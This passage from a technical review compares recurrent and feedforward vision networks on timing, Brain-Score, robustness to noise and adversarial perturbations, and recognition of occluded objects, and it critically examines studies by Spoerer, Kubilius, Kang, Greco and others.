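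The two losses can favor different behavior. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 over four steps, while another gives it 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.95. If the loss at each step is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, the losses sum to about 0.94 for the first network and 6.27 for the second, so training on the sum strongly favors the first, which answers early. At the last step the losses are about 0.11 and 0.05, so training on that step alone favors the slower network.

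Spoerer and colleagues note that their loss trains the network to converge as soon as possible, although they measured accuracy at the final step, where it was generally highest. This loss makes the early answers usable, so comparing them with later ones is a fair way to see what the extra steps add. If a network is trained only on its last output, its accuracy may rise from step to step partly because the readout was never trained to interpret the earlier activity. Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting a new readout to each step, as Kubilius and colleagues did when they compared the timing of responses in CORnet-S with that in monkeys.

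Neither loss rewards robustness if the training images are all easy. In a network with skip connections, training can then keep the loss low by making $K(h)$ close to zero, so that the later steps barely change the first answer. Training on occluded or noisy images gives the later steps more to correct, but a matched control must then be trained on the same images.

Liao and Poggio varied the readout time, training and testing their two-layer network with readout at step 2, 3, 5 or 10. Accuracy improved consistently with later readout. But the networks with later readout also did more computation, and they used more parameters because some loops had no time to affect an early readout.

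### Accuracy, Brain-Score and response timing

CORnet-S reached 73.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 57.7 percent for AlexNet and 69.6 percent for IamNN, an earlier recurrent network with a depth of 14. With a few more rounds of training it reached 74.4 percent, but Kubilius and colleagues kept the version that best matched the brain data. Much larger feedforward networks, such as PNASNet at 82.9 percent, were more accurate.

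Brain-Score, the average of four scores, measures how closely a network matches the brain. Two show how well the network's activity predicts the responses of neurons in V4 and IT to new images, based on recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, with 2,560 images. The third compares the network's errors with those of 1,472 people who saw each image for 100 ms and chose between two objects. The fourth correlates the times at which objects become decodable in CORnet-S with the times at which they became decodable from monkey IT, which Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) report in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*. For this comparison, the first pass through the network's IT area represents the period up to 150 ms, and the second pass represents the period after that.

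| Network | V4 | IT | Behavior | Timing | Brain-Score | Average without timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-S | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.25 | 0.471 | 0.544 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.412 | 0.549 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0 | 0.407 | 0.542 |
| AlexNet | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.488 |

CORnet-S had the highest Brain-Score of all the networks tested, but only because the score includes timing. The feedforward networks score 0 on timing because their response to an image does not change over time. Without the timing score, the feedforward DenseNet-169 is slightly ahead. *Brain-Score* describes an earlier version of the benchmark without timing, which also put DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 together at the top.

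The timing result is still interesting, because nobody trained CORnet-S to reproduce the monkeys' response times. But a correlation of 0.25 is weak, and the test left out images that either the network or the monkeys' IT failed to solve. The zeros for feedforward networks also depend on what counts as time. One could treat successive layers of a deep ResNet as successive moments, much as Rajaei and colleagues did, and nothing in the unrolling argument rules this out.

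Kubilius and colleagues also changed parts of the circuit one at a time, leaving timing out of the score. Having at least a few repeats in each area mattered most, followed by the wide expansion and the skip connection. Adding more repeats or a fifth area did not help. They conclude that recurrence is the main factor behind both Brain-Score and ImageNet accuracy, but removing repeats also removes computation and unrolled depth. Separating these effects would require comparing CORnet-S with a network that makes the same number of passes with separate weights. Kubilius and colleagues used the same training settings for every variant, and acknowledge that better settings might have reduced the differences.

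Brain-Score is not an entirely independent test of CORnet-S either. The researchers tried hundreds of architectures and used Brain-Score to guide the design, although they did not optimize the network on it directly.

### Direct tests of robustness

Few studies have directly tested how CORnet-S handles corruptions or adversarial perturbations. When Kubilius and colleagues write that its results on CIFAR-100 indicate "the robustness of this model", they mean that its features transfer well to a different set of clean photographs. They trained CORnet-S on ImageNet images with random cropping and flipping, neither of which resembles noise or an adversarial attack.

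In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) ran white-box PGD attacks on CORnet-S and two feedforward networks, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, using three norms to limit the perturbation. At the higher of two attack strengths, the accuracy of all three networks fell almost to chance, which is 0.1 percent for 1,000 classes. Under the max norm, this strength allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255, or one brightness level. The recurrent connections in CORnet-S did not protect it against even this very small perturbation.

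Dapello and colleagues then replaced the first block of each network with a model of V1, which has fixed filters based on measurements of monkey neurons and adds random noise to the filters' responses. This substantially improved robust accuracy in all three networks. Random noise can make an attack look weaker than it is, so they averaged the gradient over ten samples at each round of PGD and confirmed that larger perturbations eventually brought accuracy to zero. The V1 model has no recurrence, so CORnet-S's gain in robustness in this experiment came from a feedforward component.

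Their paper also gives a reason not to use Brain-Score as a proxy for robustness. Across 30 feedforward networks, accuracy under weak attacks correlated strongly (0.85) with how well a network predicted responses in V1, an area the 2019 Brain-Score did not include. The correlation doesn't show that a better match to V1 causes robustness, but it suggests that a good match to V4 and IT may be the wrong criterion for robustness.

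Dapello and colleagues compared only versions of ResNet-50 on corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that corruption error largely follows clean accuracy, so a fair test of CORnet-S on ImageNet-C would need a feedforward network that is about as accurate on clean images. ResNet-50, at about 76 percent, is a reasonable candidate. It is slightly more accurate than CORnet-S, so the comparison would not unfairly favor CORnet-S. CORnet-S would probably do better than the less accurate AlexNet even if recurrence didn't help.

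## Recognizing partly hidden objects

Suppose an image shows an ankle boot behind a handbag. The toe, the shaft and the front of a thick sole are visible, but the bag covers the heel. This makes the boot look more like a sock, and the bag's handle and buckle may lead a classifier to label the image "bag". Recurrence could help through pattern completion, discounting the occluder's features, or explaining away.

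The bicycle hypothesis describes pattern completion. Feedback from units that respond to boots activates lower-level units that respond to heels, which in turn strengthen the response of the boot units. Lateral connections could do something similar within a layer if units for soles have learned to excite units for heels.

In discounting, the loops instead suppress the units that respond to the bag's handle and buckle, so these features contribute little to the final scores. The heel is still missing, but the classifier now relies on the toe, shaft and sole.

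Explaining away uses the bag to reinterpret the missing heel. Suppose that boots and socks are equally common, and that a thick sole is four times as likely to appear in an image of a boot. An unobstructed boot shows no heel in 5 percent of images, perhaps because of the camera angle, and a sock shows none in 90 percent. If the network ignores the bag, the odds of a boot against a sock are

$$4\times\frac{0.05}{0.90}\approx 0.22$$

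which makes the probability of a boot about 18 percent. But if the bag is standing where the heel would be, no heel would be visible in either case. Both probabilities become 1, the odds rise to 4, and the probability of a boot is 80 percent. The missing heel no longer counts as evidence for a sock, because the bag accounts for it.

These mechanisms overlap. A network that suppresses the handle because it belongs to a bag is both discounting and explaining away, and either could make completion easier. But completion should help even when part of the object is deleted rather than covered, whereas discounting and explaining away need an occluder.

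### Completion in the LVis model

Some physiological evidence supports completion. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, a 2019 review, describes a study in which neurons responded to occluded objects 55 ms later than to visible ones. V2 also responded to the occluded objects 30 ms before V1, which suggests feedback from V2. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) provides causal evidence from illusory contours, which are edges that an observer perceives where the image has none. Stimulating the V1 neurons that encode such a contour made other V1 neurons complete the pattern with no image present, although an illusory contour is much simpler than the hidden half of an object such as a boot.

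The research group behind the bicycle hypothesis also built a model of completion, called LVis. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (O’Reilly, Wyatte and colleagues, 2013) describes the network, which has layers for V1, V2/V4 and IT and connections in both directions between them. LVis learned to recognize computer-rendered objects from 100 categories. To hide parts of an object, the researchers replaced soft-edged circular patches with the background gray. This removes features without adding any from an occluder, so it tests completion more or less by itself.

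At each cycle, they compared the activity in every layer with that layer's final activity for the same object in full view. With 50 percent occlusion, the IT layer reached the same pattern as for the whole object, while the V2/V4 layer completed only part of its pattern. The correct answer appeared about 15 cycles after IT first responded, compared with about 10 for clearer images. Setting the top-down weights to zero weakened completion, especially at high occlusion. So the feedback filled in missing features, much as the bicycle hypothesis of Wyatte and colleagues requires.

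However, LVis recognized occluded objects just as accurately without its top-down connections. O'Reilly and colleagues had expected a gain, and their explanation for the result applies to completion in general. Feedback depends on the first guess, which comes from the same incomplete image. If the toe and shaft of a boot suggest a boot, feedback fills in a boot's heel, but if they suggest a sock, it fills in a sock's heel and makes the mistake harder to correct. Completion improves accuracy only if the higher layers have additional information, such as context or input from another sense.

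LVis was more robust to occlusion than two feedforward networks with the same layers. On new, unoccluded objects, after a vote over several shifted and resized versions of each image, its accuracy was 86.5 percent, while the better feedforward network reached 90.7 percent. At high occlusion LVis was more accurate, and on familiar objects the feedforward network's accuracy fell to as little as 66 percent of LVis's. O'Reilly and colleagues credit inhibition within each layer, which lets only the most active units stay on. When half the object is missing and the input is weak, the inhibition weakens too, so the remaining evidence still gets through. The feedforward network instead had fixed negative biases, which may have silenced weakly driven units.

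This account is plausible, but the feedforward networks also used a different learning rule. And adjusting activity to the strength of the input is a form of normalization, which does not necessarily require a loop. O'Reilly and colleagues mention that several successful computer vision models already use normalization.

### Discounting debris and other occluders

In their digit experiments, Spoerer and colleagues put actual shapes in front of the target. They trained a separate network for each condition and tested it on the same kind of image. The feedforward controls B-F and B-K have extra parameters because B-F has twice as many feature maps and B-K has larger kernels. The table gives the percentage of errors.

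| Network | Parameters | 10 fragments | 30 fragments | 50 fragments | 3 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9,898 | 6.24 | 40.73 | 75.63 | 9.35 | 19.57 |
| B-F | 38,218 | 4.23 | 31.16 | 68.49 | 6.30 | 16.50 |
| B-K | 26,794 | 1.73 | 11.68 | 29.58 | 3.74 | 13.97 |
| BT | 19,114 | 1.30 | 7.31 | 17.01 | 3.97 | 15.80 |
| BL | 28,330 | 0.77 | 3.72 | 11.13 | 2.45 | 12.31 |
| BLT | 37,546 | 0.80 | 3.70 | 9.32 | 1.85 | 11.50 |

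Under heavy debris, BLT made fewer than a third as many errors as B-K, the best feedforward network. Parameter count alone does not explain this, since B-F has slightly more parameters than BLT and did far worse. B-K's difficulty was specifically with the debris, since it had learned what the digits look like. Among the networks trained on heavy debris, B-K had an error rate of only 0.34 percent on clean digits, compared with 0.55 percent for BLT and 3.10 percent for BT.

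The results fit discounting fairly well. Debris will often mislead a network that just adds up digit features, so suppressing the stray pieces should help a lot. Suppression is less useful in clutter, where the network must identify every digit, and BLT's advantage over B-K was smaller there. With five overlapping digits, BLT made 18 percent fewer errors. But Spoerer and colleagues did not examine how the loops produced the gain, and they note that completion could also have contributed.

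Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, looked for discounting more directly, using more varied objects. Each image has a target behind two other objects, which hide between 20 and 80 percent of it in the digit and clothing images. The targets are handwritten digits, items of clothing or 79 kinds of household object. Ernst and colleagues also added a feedforward control, B-D, which has four convolutional layers instead of two. For the digits, it has exactly as many parameters as BL (28,394). These are the error percentages for images from a single viewpoint:

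| Target | B-K | B-D | BT | BL | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, random position | 42.9 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| Digits, centered | 30.5 | 16.0 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Clothing, random position | 51.4 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 35.2 |
| Clothing, centered | 29.2 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| Household objects, centered | 28.4 | 19.9 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 21.2 |

With two extra layers, B-D beat every recurrent network when the target was in the center, but not when its position varied. Ernst and colleagues suggest that B-D learned which part of a centered target usually stays visible, while the recurrent networks learned something more general about occlusion. This may be right, but B-D is shallower than BLT, which is eight layers deep when unrolled over its four time steps. A deeper control might have closed the gap for random positions too. The household objects are the most realistic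 images in the set, but they are a weak test, because a classifier with a single layer of weights had an error rate of 25.0 percent on them, slightly lower than BT's.

To see what the recurrent connections were doing, Ernst and colleagues tracked BLT's activity over the four time steps. Its response to an occluded digit moved closer to the average response to unoccluded digits of the correct class, and further from the responses to the occluders. They also mapped how much each part of the image contributed to the network's answer. An average pixel of the visible target accounted for 0.112 percent of the total at the first step and 0.209 percent at the last. At the last step, an average occluder pixel accounted for 0.093 percent, barely more than the 0.090 percent for a background pixel.

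By the last step, the occluder had little more influence than empty background. Discounting predicts this, but the result doesn't show that discounting needs a loop, because a good feedforward classifier might show the same progression from layer to layer. Images from two viewpoints add some support. The target appears at the same place in both views while the occluders shift, which gives the network a cue about what to ignore. Errors fell for all the networks, and the recurrent ones usually gained a larger relative advantage. For digits in random positions, BL had an error rate of 13.7 percent and B-D 19.2 percent.

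### Explaining away in deeper networks

Kang, Midler and colleagues argue in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (2026) that most earlier comparisons could not settle whether recurrence has an advantage. Some used feedforward networks that had never trained on occluded images, or compared architectures as different as the AlexNet and 152-layer ResNet in the study by Rajaei and colleagues. Others trained comparable networks properly, but those networks had only two hidden layers, and one dataset consisted of printed digits that always had the same shape. The criticism clearly applies to the digit experiments of Spoerer and colleagues, and partly to those of Ernst and colleagues, whose four-layer B-D had no recurrent counterpart of the same depth.

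Kang and colleagues therefore trained 23 architectures on a new set of images. Each image combines two small grayscale pictures, each showing a T-shirt, pullover, bag or ankle boot. Both items have a random rotation and position, and the front item hides 50 to 75 percent of the one behind. The set has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the test images use items the networks have not seen. In the main task, the network names both items. For each architecture, the researchers tried 90 random combinations of training settings and then trained five networks with the best combination, so poor settings are unlikely to explain why one architecture performed worse than another.

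The basic feedforward network, FF, has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The basic recurrent network, Rec, has the same number of layers, but each layer keeps a memory of its earlier activity, and learned gates control what is stored. Rec normally identifies the front item at the next-to-last time step and the hidden item at the last. Other versions run for five or ten steps, identify the items in reverse order, or add top-down connections. Many of the top-down versions were hard to train and performed poorly, so the study includes only four that performed competitively with Rec.

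The recurrent networks were more accurate than FF when they had the same number of layers. A version of Rec that stopped after one step had the same parameters as the full Rec but did worse than every other network, so the extra parameters don't explain the advantage. Running the recurrent networks for five steps instead of two clearly improved accuracy. But a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers, each four times as wide as those in FF, beat most of the recurrent networks and came close to the best one, the ten-step Rec.

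Kang and colleagues define a network's computational depth as the largest number of successive layers of computation that the input can pass through. For a simple network with lateral loops, this is the number of layers plus the number of repeats. Accuracy correlated strongly with computational depth up to about eight and then leveled off, while it correlated only weakly with the number of parameters. Accuracy dropped a little when some layers of the twelve-layer network shared weights, as they do in a recurrent network, so repeating the same computation gave no benefit beyond the depth it added. Recurrence did save parameters, and among networks with equal numbers of parameters, the recurrent ones performed much better.

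### Testing whether the occluder's identity helps

If a recurrent network explains the occluder away, then recognizing the bag should help it recognize the boot. Kang and colleagues first tested this by comparing networks trained to name both items with networks trained to name only the hidden one. Almost all the recurrent networks that named the front item first were better at naming the hidden item than recurrent networks trained to name only the hidden one. Feedforward networks, which name both items at once, were slightly worse at naming the hidden item when they also had to name the front one.

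If the extra labels improved training in some general way, having to name the hidden item should also help a network name the front one, but the researchers found no such gain. The front item is fully visible, however, which leaves less room for improvement and weakens this control. A better test compares two kinds of recurrent network that train on the same labels and name the hidden item at the same computational depth, but name the items in opposite orders. The networks that named the front item first were better at naming the hidden one.

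The researchers also stopped Rec after its first step and replaced its stored activity with activity from another image, which had the same hidden item but a front item that differed in category, orientation or both. Accuracy on the hidden item dropped significantly. When the other image instead had the same front item and a different hidden item, accuracy on the front item changed little.

So the second step depends on what the network stored about the front item. It is less certain that it depends on the item's identity, because a bag at a different angle also leaves different parts of the boot visible. The two sets of images had similar percentages hidden, but the hidden parts may still have differed. The swap did the most damage in the lower layers, and Rec has no top-down connections that could carry the label "bag" to them. The useful information may therefore be closer to which edges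 belong to the front object than to what that object is.

In the most important control, Kang and colleagues gave feedforward networks the same ordering by attaching the readout for the front item to an earlier layer than the readout for the hidden item. They compared this with the reverse arrangement, keeping the hidden item's readout at the same depth in both. All three feedforward designs they tried identified the hidden item more accurately when they identified the front item first. Explaining away therefore doesn't require recurrence. The benefit comes from processing the occluder first, though a recurrent network implements this order more naturally because it already produces answers at successive times.

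The effect also appeared in more realistic images. The researchers rendered about 164,000 scenes in which one object hides 30 to 50 percent of another against a room background. They then further trained CORnet-R, already trained on ImageNet, on ten types of object. At every number of time steps they tested, CORnet-R recognized the hidden object better if it had learned to name the front object first. The gap shrank as the number of steps increased, so additional processing partly made up for the less helpful order. CORnet-R has loops only within its areas, so this effect did not depend on top-down feedback either.

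Kang and colleagues describe the gain from explaining away as modest. It also depends on training the network to identify the occluder, which ordinary image classification does not do. Their recurrent networks trained to identify only the hidden object had the same kind of loops and were given the same kind of images, but did not get the full benefit.

### A preview of the occluder helps people

Kang and colleagues then looked for explaining away in people. Participants saw a single item for half a second, followed almost immediately by two overlapping items for 400 ms. The front item covered between 70 and 90 percent of the one behind it. Participants then chose which of two pictures showed the hidden item. The single item shown first was either the occluder or a random item.

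People were correct in 76.5 percent of trials after seeing the occluder and in 72.5 percent after seeing a random item, and they responded about 40 ms faster after seeing the occluder. The advantage appeared at low, medium and high levels of occlusion within this range. Only 41 of the 182 people who started the online task passed the quality checks, but each of them did both kinds of trial, so differences in skill between participants cannot explain the result.

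Kang and colleagues argue that ordinary priming cannot explain the effect either, because priming makes people more likely to report what they have just seen, which here would be the wrong answer. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment had no trials without a preview. A random item might have distracted people or given them a third object to track, in which case some of the four-point difference would come from the random preview making the task harder rather than from the occluder preview making it easier.

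### Combining completion with explaining away

LVis completed patterns without becoming more accurate, partly because its feedback contained no information beyond the incomplete image. Recon-Net, another model by Kang and colleagues, receives the occluded image but also a picture of the occluder alone. Its task is to produce a complete picture of the hidden item.

Recon-Net includes an image generator, trained on whole items, that turns a list of 62 numbers into a picture. Another part estimates those numbers. At each of five time steps, it compares the generator's current picture with the two input images and corrects the numbers. For the boot, the first picture might look something like a pullover. Since this does not match the visible toe, the corrections would move the picture toward a boot over the next steps. The model can ignore a mismatch where the bag is, because it has the bag's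 location.

Kang and colleagues passed the images completed by Recon-Net to a classifier trained only on whole objects. It did almost as well as a classifier trained directly on occluded images. Without Recon-Net, the first classifier's accuracy was about 20 percent lower on occluded images than on whole ones. So completion can support recognition if the network also has information about the occluder. Results were similar when the researchers withheld the separate image of the occluder, possibly because the network learned to extract it from the occluded image.

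Recon-Net, however, worked poorly when the hidden item could appear at any angle and position, and the researchers had to add separately trained networks to estimate and undo the rotation and shift. Ordinary classifiers handled such images without these additions. Reconstructing a hidden object is harder than naming it, and if only a label is needed, training a classifier on occluded images is simpler and works about as well.

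### Fifteen models compared with people

The studies so far trained their networks on images with occluders. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, asked whether recurrence helps networks that have not had this training. They took 15 networks, trained them on ImageNet and then on 32,000 images of eight categories, such as cats, buses and bananas. These images varied in background and color, but the researchers did not add occluders to them. They then tested the networks on 16 manipulations:

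- Two levels of clutter behind the object.
- Black blobs covering 40 or 80 percent of the object.
- Deletion of 40 or 80 percent of the object.
- A full cover with holes, again hiding 40 or 80 percent.
- Phase scrambling, which keeps the overall strength of the coarse and fine patterns in an image but shifts some of them out of alignment.

The blobs, deletions and holes each came in a version with many small pieces and a version with a few large ones. After excluding people with low accuracy, the researchers had 218 participants, who saw each image for 50 ms, with or without a mask. The mask significantly reduced accuracy on the eight harder conditions but not on the nine easier ones, one of which was presumably the unmanipulated control. People therefore seem to rely on recurrent processing to recognize the harder images.

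The networks came from the CORnet family, the family of B, BL, BT and BLT, and the purely feedforward VGG family. Maniquet and colleagues added new CORnet variants with top-down connections. They also added two deeper feedforward controls, one with about as many parameters as CORnet-S and the other with about as many as BLT.

Recurrent networks performed better than the small feedforward networks they were built from, but about the same as feedforward networks of similar size. Accuracy correlated with the number of parameters (0.69), and more strongly on the harder images (0.75). In a statistical model that included both size and recurrence, only size had a significant effect. VGG16, a feedforward network with 110 million parameters, was the most accurate, by about 10 percent on average. Neither lateral nor top-down connections showed a particular strength on any type of image.

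The larger networks, recurrent or not, also matched people more closely in which manipulations were hard for them. Recurrence affected the specific mistakes, such as how often a network called a cat a bird, but not in the expected direction. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones made less humanlike mistakes (a correlation of −0.84 between size and similarity to human mistakes), while the feedforward networks showed no such trend.

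These results are strong evidence against a large, general advantage for recurrence on difficult images, but they don't rule out a small one. After accounting for size, the estimated gain from recurrence was 1.3 percentage points, and 15 networks are too few to distinguish that from zero. Parameter count is also an awkward measure of size here, because extra time steps add computation without adding parameters, and because larger networks in this set were often deeper. Maniquet and colleagues acknowledge that if size meant the number of units, recurrence would improve accuracy without making the network bigger.

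Even when the same percentage of the object was hidden, the type of occlusion affected people and networks differently. At 80 percent, people recognized objects well behind many small blobs but poorly through many small holes, while the networks did worse than expected with the blobs and better than expected with the holes. Maniquet and colleagues suspect that the large black area in the images with holes distracted people. A single occlusion score can therefore make a network look more or less humanlike depending on how the researchers hid the object.

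### Whether training on occluded images is what matters

Recurrent networks had a clear advantage over shallow feedforward networks when all the networks were trained on occluded images. When none were, recurrent networks had little or no advantage over feedforward networks of similar size. One likely reason is that recurrent connections can't learn about occluders from unoccluded images. They can learn to suppress an occluder's features, or to use the occluder to account for a missing part of an object, only if doing so reduces the training loss. But the two groups of studies also used different images, network sizes and controls, so the comparison is only suggestive.

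Kang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their classifiers trained on whole items did badly on occluded ones, whether they were recurrent or feedforward, so recurrence did not substitute for training on occluded items. Networks trained only on items that were 50 to 75 percent hidden transferred very well, doing even better on whole items than on occluded ones.

Kang and colleagues also compared the activity of networks trained with and without occlusion. The activity was almost the same for whole items but differed for occluded ones, and the difference grew toward the higher layers. They infer that a network trained on ordinary photographs may need only its top layers retrained on occluded images. If this works for large networks, it would make an existing feedforward classifier more robust to occlusion with little retraining. A recurrent model would then need to outperform the retrained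 classifier to justify its recurrent connections.

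## Lateral connections compared with top-down feedback under noise

In the occlusion experiments of Spoerer and colleagues and of Ernst and colleagues, networks with only lateral connections consistently made fewer errors than networks with only top-down ones. The lateral-only networks also had more parameters, so the result does not show which type of connection is more useful. It is more informative to compare networks that have only lateral connections with networks that have both types, and noisy images are a good test case. The effect of adding top-down feedback may depend on how the feedback connections are trained. In the networks discussed here, they are trained on the classification task along with the rest of the network, with no separate objective such as reconstructing the image.

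### Switching off connections in a trained network

Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, trained a six-layer network with lateral and top-down connections (BLT) to classify photographs. At the same time, they trained it so that the similarities between its responses to different images changed over time as they did in MEG recordings from 15 people. BLT classified 73.9 percent of the test photographs correctly. Two feedforward networks of roughly similar size reached about 64 percent, even though their units could build up activity over several time steps.

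To find out which connections BLT relied on, the researchers silenced a growing share of its lateral or top-down connections, a procedure they call virtual cooling. Across the whole network, silencing either type had a comparable effect on accuracy, though the effect was perhaps slightly stronger for lateral connections. Connections in lower layers mattered most, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers cut the top-down input to the layer that modeled the earliest visual areas.

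Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues later cited this experiment as showing that lateral connections contribute more than feedback, which is a stronger claim than Kietzmann and colleagues made. Silencing a connection also shows only how much a trained network depends on it, and a network trained without that connection might have learned to perform well. The cooling experiments tested only accuracy and the match to brain activity, not resistance to noise.

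### Feedback with and without dropout

Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, trained separate networks with and without feedback. All have three convolutional layers with lateral connections and process each CIFAR-10 image for ten time steps. Half also have feedback from the third layer to the first. The paper calls the other half "feedforward", but "lateral-only" is more accurate because they have lateral loops.

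In the feedback networks, the first layer computes its activity in three stages:

$$\begin{aligned}
h_t^{\text{up}}&=\sigma(W*x+U*h_{t-1}^{1})\\
h_t^{\text{down}}&=\text{Upsample}(h_{t-1}^{3})\\
h_t^{1}&=\sigma\big(V*[h_t^{\text{up}}\,\|\,h_t^{\text{down}}]\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line combines the image $x$ with the layer's own earlier activity. The second line enlarges the third layer's earlier maps to the size of the first layer's. The third line stacks the two sets of maps (the symbol $\|$) and merges them with another convolution, $V$. The function $\sigma$ is tanh, which squeezes every value to between −1 and 1.

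The feedback pathway accounts for 27.8 percent of the network's parameters. To compensate, Greco and colleagues gave the lateral-only networks more feature maps in every layer, for a total of 1,570,522 parameters, compared with 1,590,602 in the networks with feedback.

They also varied dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some units to zero, using a probability of 0.5 for half the networks and no dropout for the rest. They trained ten networks for each of the four combinations, starting from different random weights, because a difference between two individual networks may be due to chance. The training loss summed the errors at all ten time steps, and the training images contained no noise. On clean test images, all four types reached about 70 percent accuracy, with the lateral-only networks slightly ahead.

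Greco and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to between 5 and 95 percent of the pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and clipped the results to that range. Without dropout, as the noise increased, the feedback networks had a lower best accuracy than the lateral-only networks and were less able to sustain it over the time steps. With dropout the order reversed, and the networks with both feedback and dropout were the most accurate of all.

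Under strong adversarial attacks, however, the feedback networks did better than the lateral-only ones even without dropout. Dropout again improved them, and the combination did best. The result without dropout doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that there is no evidence of robustness from feedback alone.

Greco and colleagues used FGSM, a weak attack, in a black-box setting. They computed the perturbations on a separate two-layer feedforward network and showed the same altered images to all the recurrent networks. The feedback networks may have done better simply because they differed more from the network that produced the attack. At the largest perturbation, 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels out of 255), all four types had accuracies of roughly 34 to 40 percent, so the advantage was at most a few points.

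Although their parameter counts are equal, the networks also differ in computation and effective depth. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, a time step with feedback requires about 19 percent more multiplications than one without. The difference in effective depth is much larger. When the networks are unrolled over ten time steps, the longest path has 12 convolutions in a lateral-only network and 49 in a feedback network.

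Kang and colleagues found that such depth explained much of the benefit of recurrence for occluded objects, so it could explain some of the benefit here. Depth cannot be the whole explanation, because the feedback networks were just as deep without dropout and did worse under noise. But deep networks can be harder to train well, and dropout may have helped the deeper networks more. A lateral-only control with more layers would help separate the effects of feedback and depth.

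### Ten noisy samples or one noisy image

Greco and colleagues drew new Gaussian noise at every time step, so each network saw ten different noisy versions of the same photograph. In an ordinary noisy photograph, such as one from ImageNet-C, the noise stays the same at every time step.

Suppose a pixel on a light stripe has a true value of 0.7, and a neighboring pixel on a dark stripe has a true value of 0.3. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 affects both pixels independently, and for simplicity there is no clipping. The observed difference between the pixels is then 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of

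$$0.8\times\sqrt{2}\approx 1.13$$

In a single noisy image, the dark pixel therefore looks brighter than the light one about 36 percent of the time. If a network averages ten independently noisy images, the standard deviation of the difference falls to

$$\frac{1.13}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.36$$

and the pixels appear in the wrong order only about 13 percent of the time. If all ten images contain the same noise, averaging changes nothing, and the chance of error stays at 36 percent.

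A recurrent network can do something like this averaging because it carries activity from one step to the next. Lateral connections are enough for that, so averaging alone does not explain why feedback helped in the networks trained with dropout. But dropout silenced units at random at every time step, which may have made these networks better at averaging by training them to combine unreliable information over time. This would help a lot when the noise also changes at every step, but much less with a fixed noisy photograph.

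The adversarial images stayed the same at every step, so averaging can't explain the gain on them. But a result for adversarial images can't replace a test with random noise. Repeating the noise test with the same noise at every step would show how much of the gain under noise depends on redrawing it. Another useful control would be to give a single-pass network the average of the ten noisy images. The existing noise result is most relevant to a camera or an eye that receives changing noise from a still scene.

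### Whether fewer dimensions explain the result

Greco and colleagues explain their findings by two complementary effects. Dropout prevents co-adaptation, in which units come to rely on the exact activity of particular other units, so that noise in one unit also disrupts those that rely on it. Because any unit may be missing during training with dropout, the network learns to spread information across many units. Dropout also makes activity more variable, which feedback is supposed to counteract by using information from the higher layer to confine the lower layer's activity to fewer dimensions.

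The number of dimensions here is the number of independent ways in which activity varies between images. The first layer of a feedback network has 65,536 units, but if their activity always depended on the same 20 underlying quantities, it would have only 20 dimensions. To estimate the number, the researchers found the two nearest neighbors of each activity pattern and divided the larger distance by the smaller. For data with $d$ dimensions, this ratio $\mu$ follows

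$$P(\mu>x)=x^{-d}$$

so its median is $2^{1/d}$. That is about 1.15 for five dimensions and 1.01 for fifty. In a space with many dimensions, the second neighbor is usually barely farther away than the first.

The results on clean and adversarial images support the account. After merging with the feedback, the first layer's activity generally had fewer dimensions in networks trained with dropout than in those trained without it. The feedback signal itself also had fewer dimensions with dropout. The feedback does shape what the first layer represents, since the merged activity resembled the feedback signal more closely than the bottom-up signal, and dropout strengthened this tendency.

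On the noisy images, however, the merged activity had more dimensions in networks with dropout than in those without, even though the networks with dropout were more robust. This is a problem for the account because noise was the disturbance against which feedback helped only when combined with dropout. Greco and colleagues point out that networks with both feedback and dropout were the only ones in which merging lowered the number of dimensions for every kind of image at the last time step. But on noisy images, merging also lowered the number in feedback networks without dropout, which did worse than networks with only lateral connections.

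The evidence that dropout spreads information across units is more consistent. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 units from the first layer and measured how much information their activity carried about the object's class. On noisy images, the information in the merged activity rose faster with the number of units when the network had trained with dropout (a slope of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ without it). The pattern reversed on clean images, which suggests that dropout makes the network somewhat less precise on ordinary images but more reliable on unfamiliar ones.

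All these measurements are correlational. A stronger test would reduce the dimensionality of a lateral-only network's activity, for example with a narrow layer, and check whether the network becomes more robust. If it did, top-down feedback would be only one way to get the benefit.

### Faster answers

Feedback also affected how soon the networks could answer. Greco and colleagues stopped each network once the entropy of its output, a measure of its uncertainty, fell below a threshold. They chose each network's threshold to maximize its accuracy minus the fraction of the ten steps it used. Feedback improved a combined score for accuracy and speed, with or without dropout. The networks with both feedback and dropout answered about twice as fast as lateral-only networks without dropout, but lost about 10 percent in accuracy.

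Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the scoring rule. One time step is a tenth of the maximum, so under this rule saving a step is worth ten percentage points of accuracy. A different threshold would probably suit an application that needs reliable answers. A step with feedback also requires more computation, so halving the number of steps saves less than half the work.

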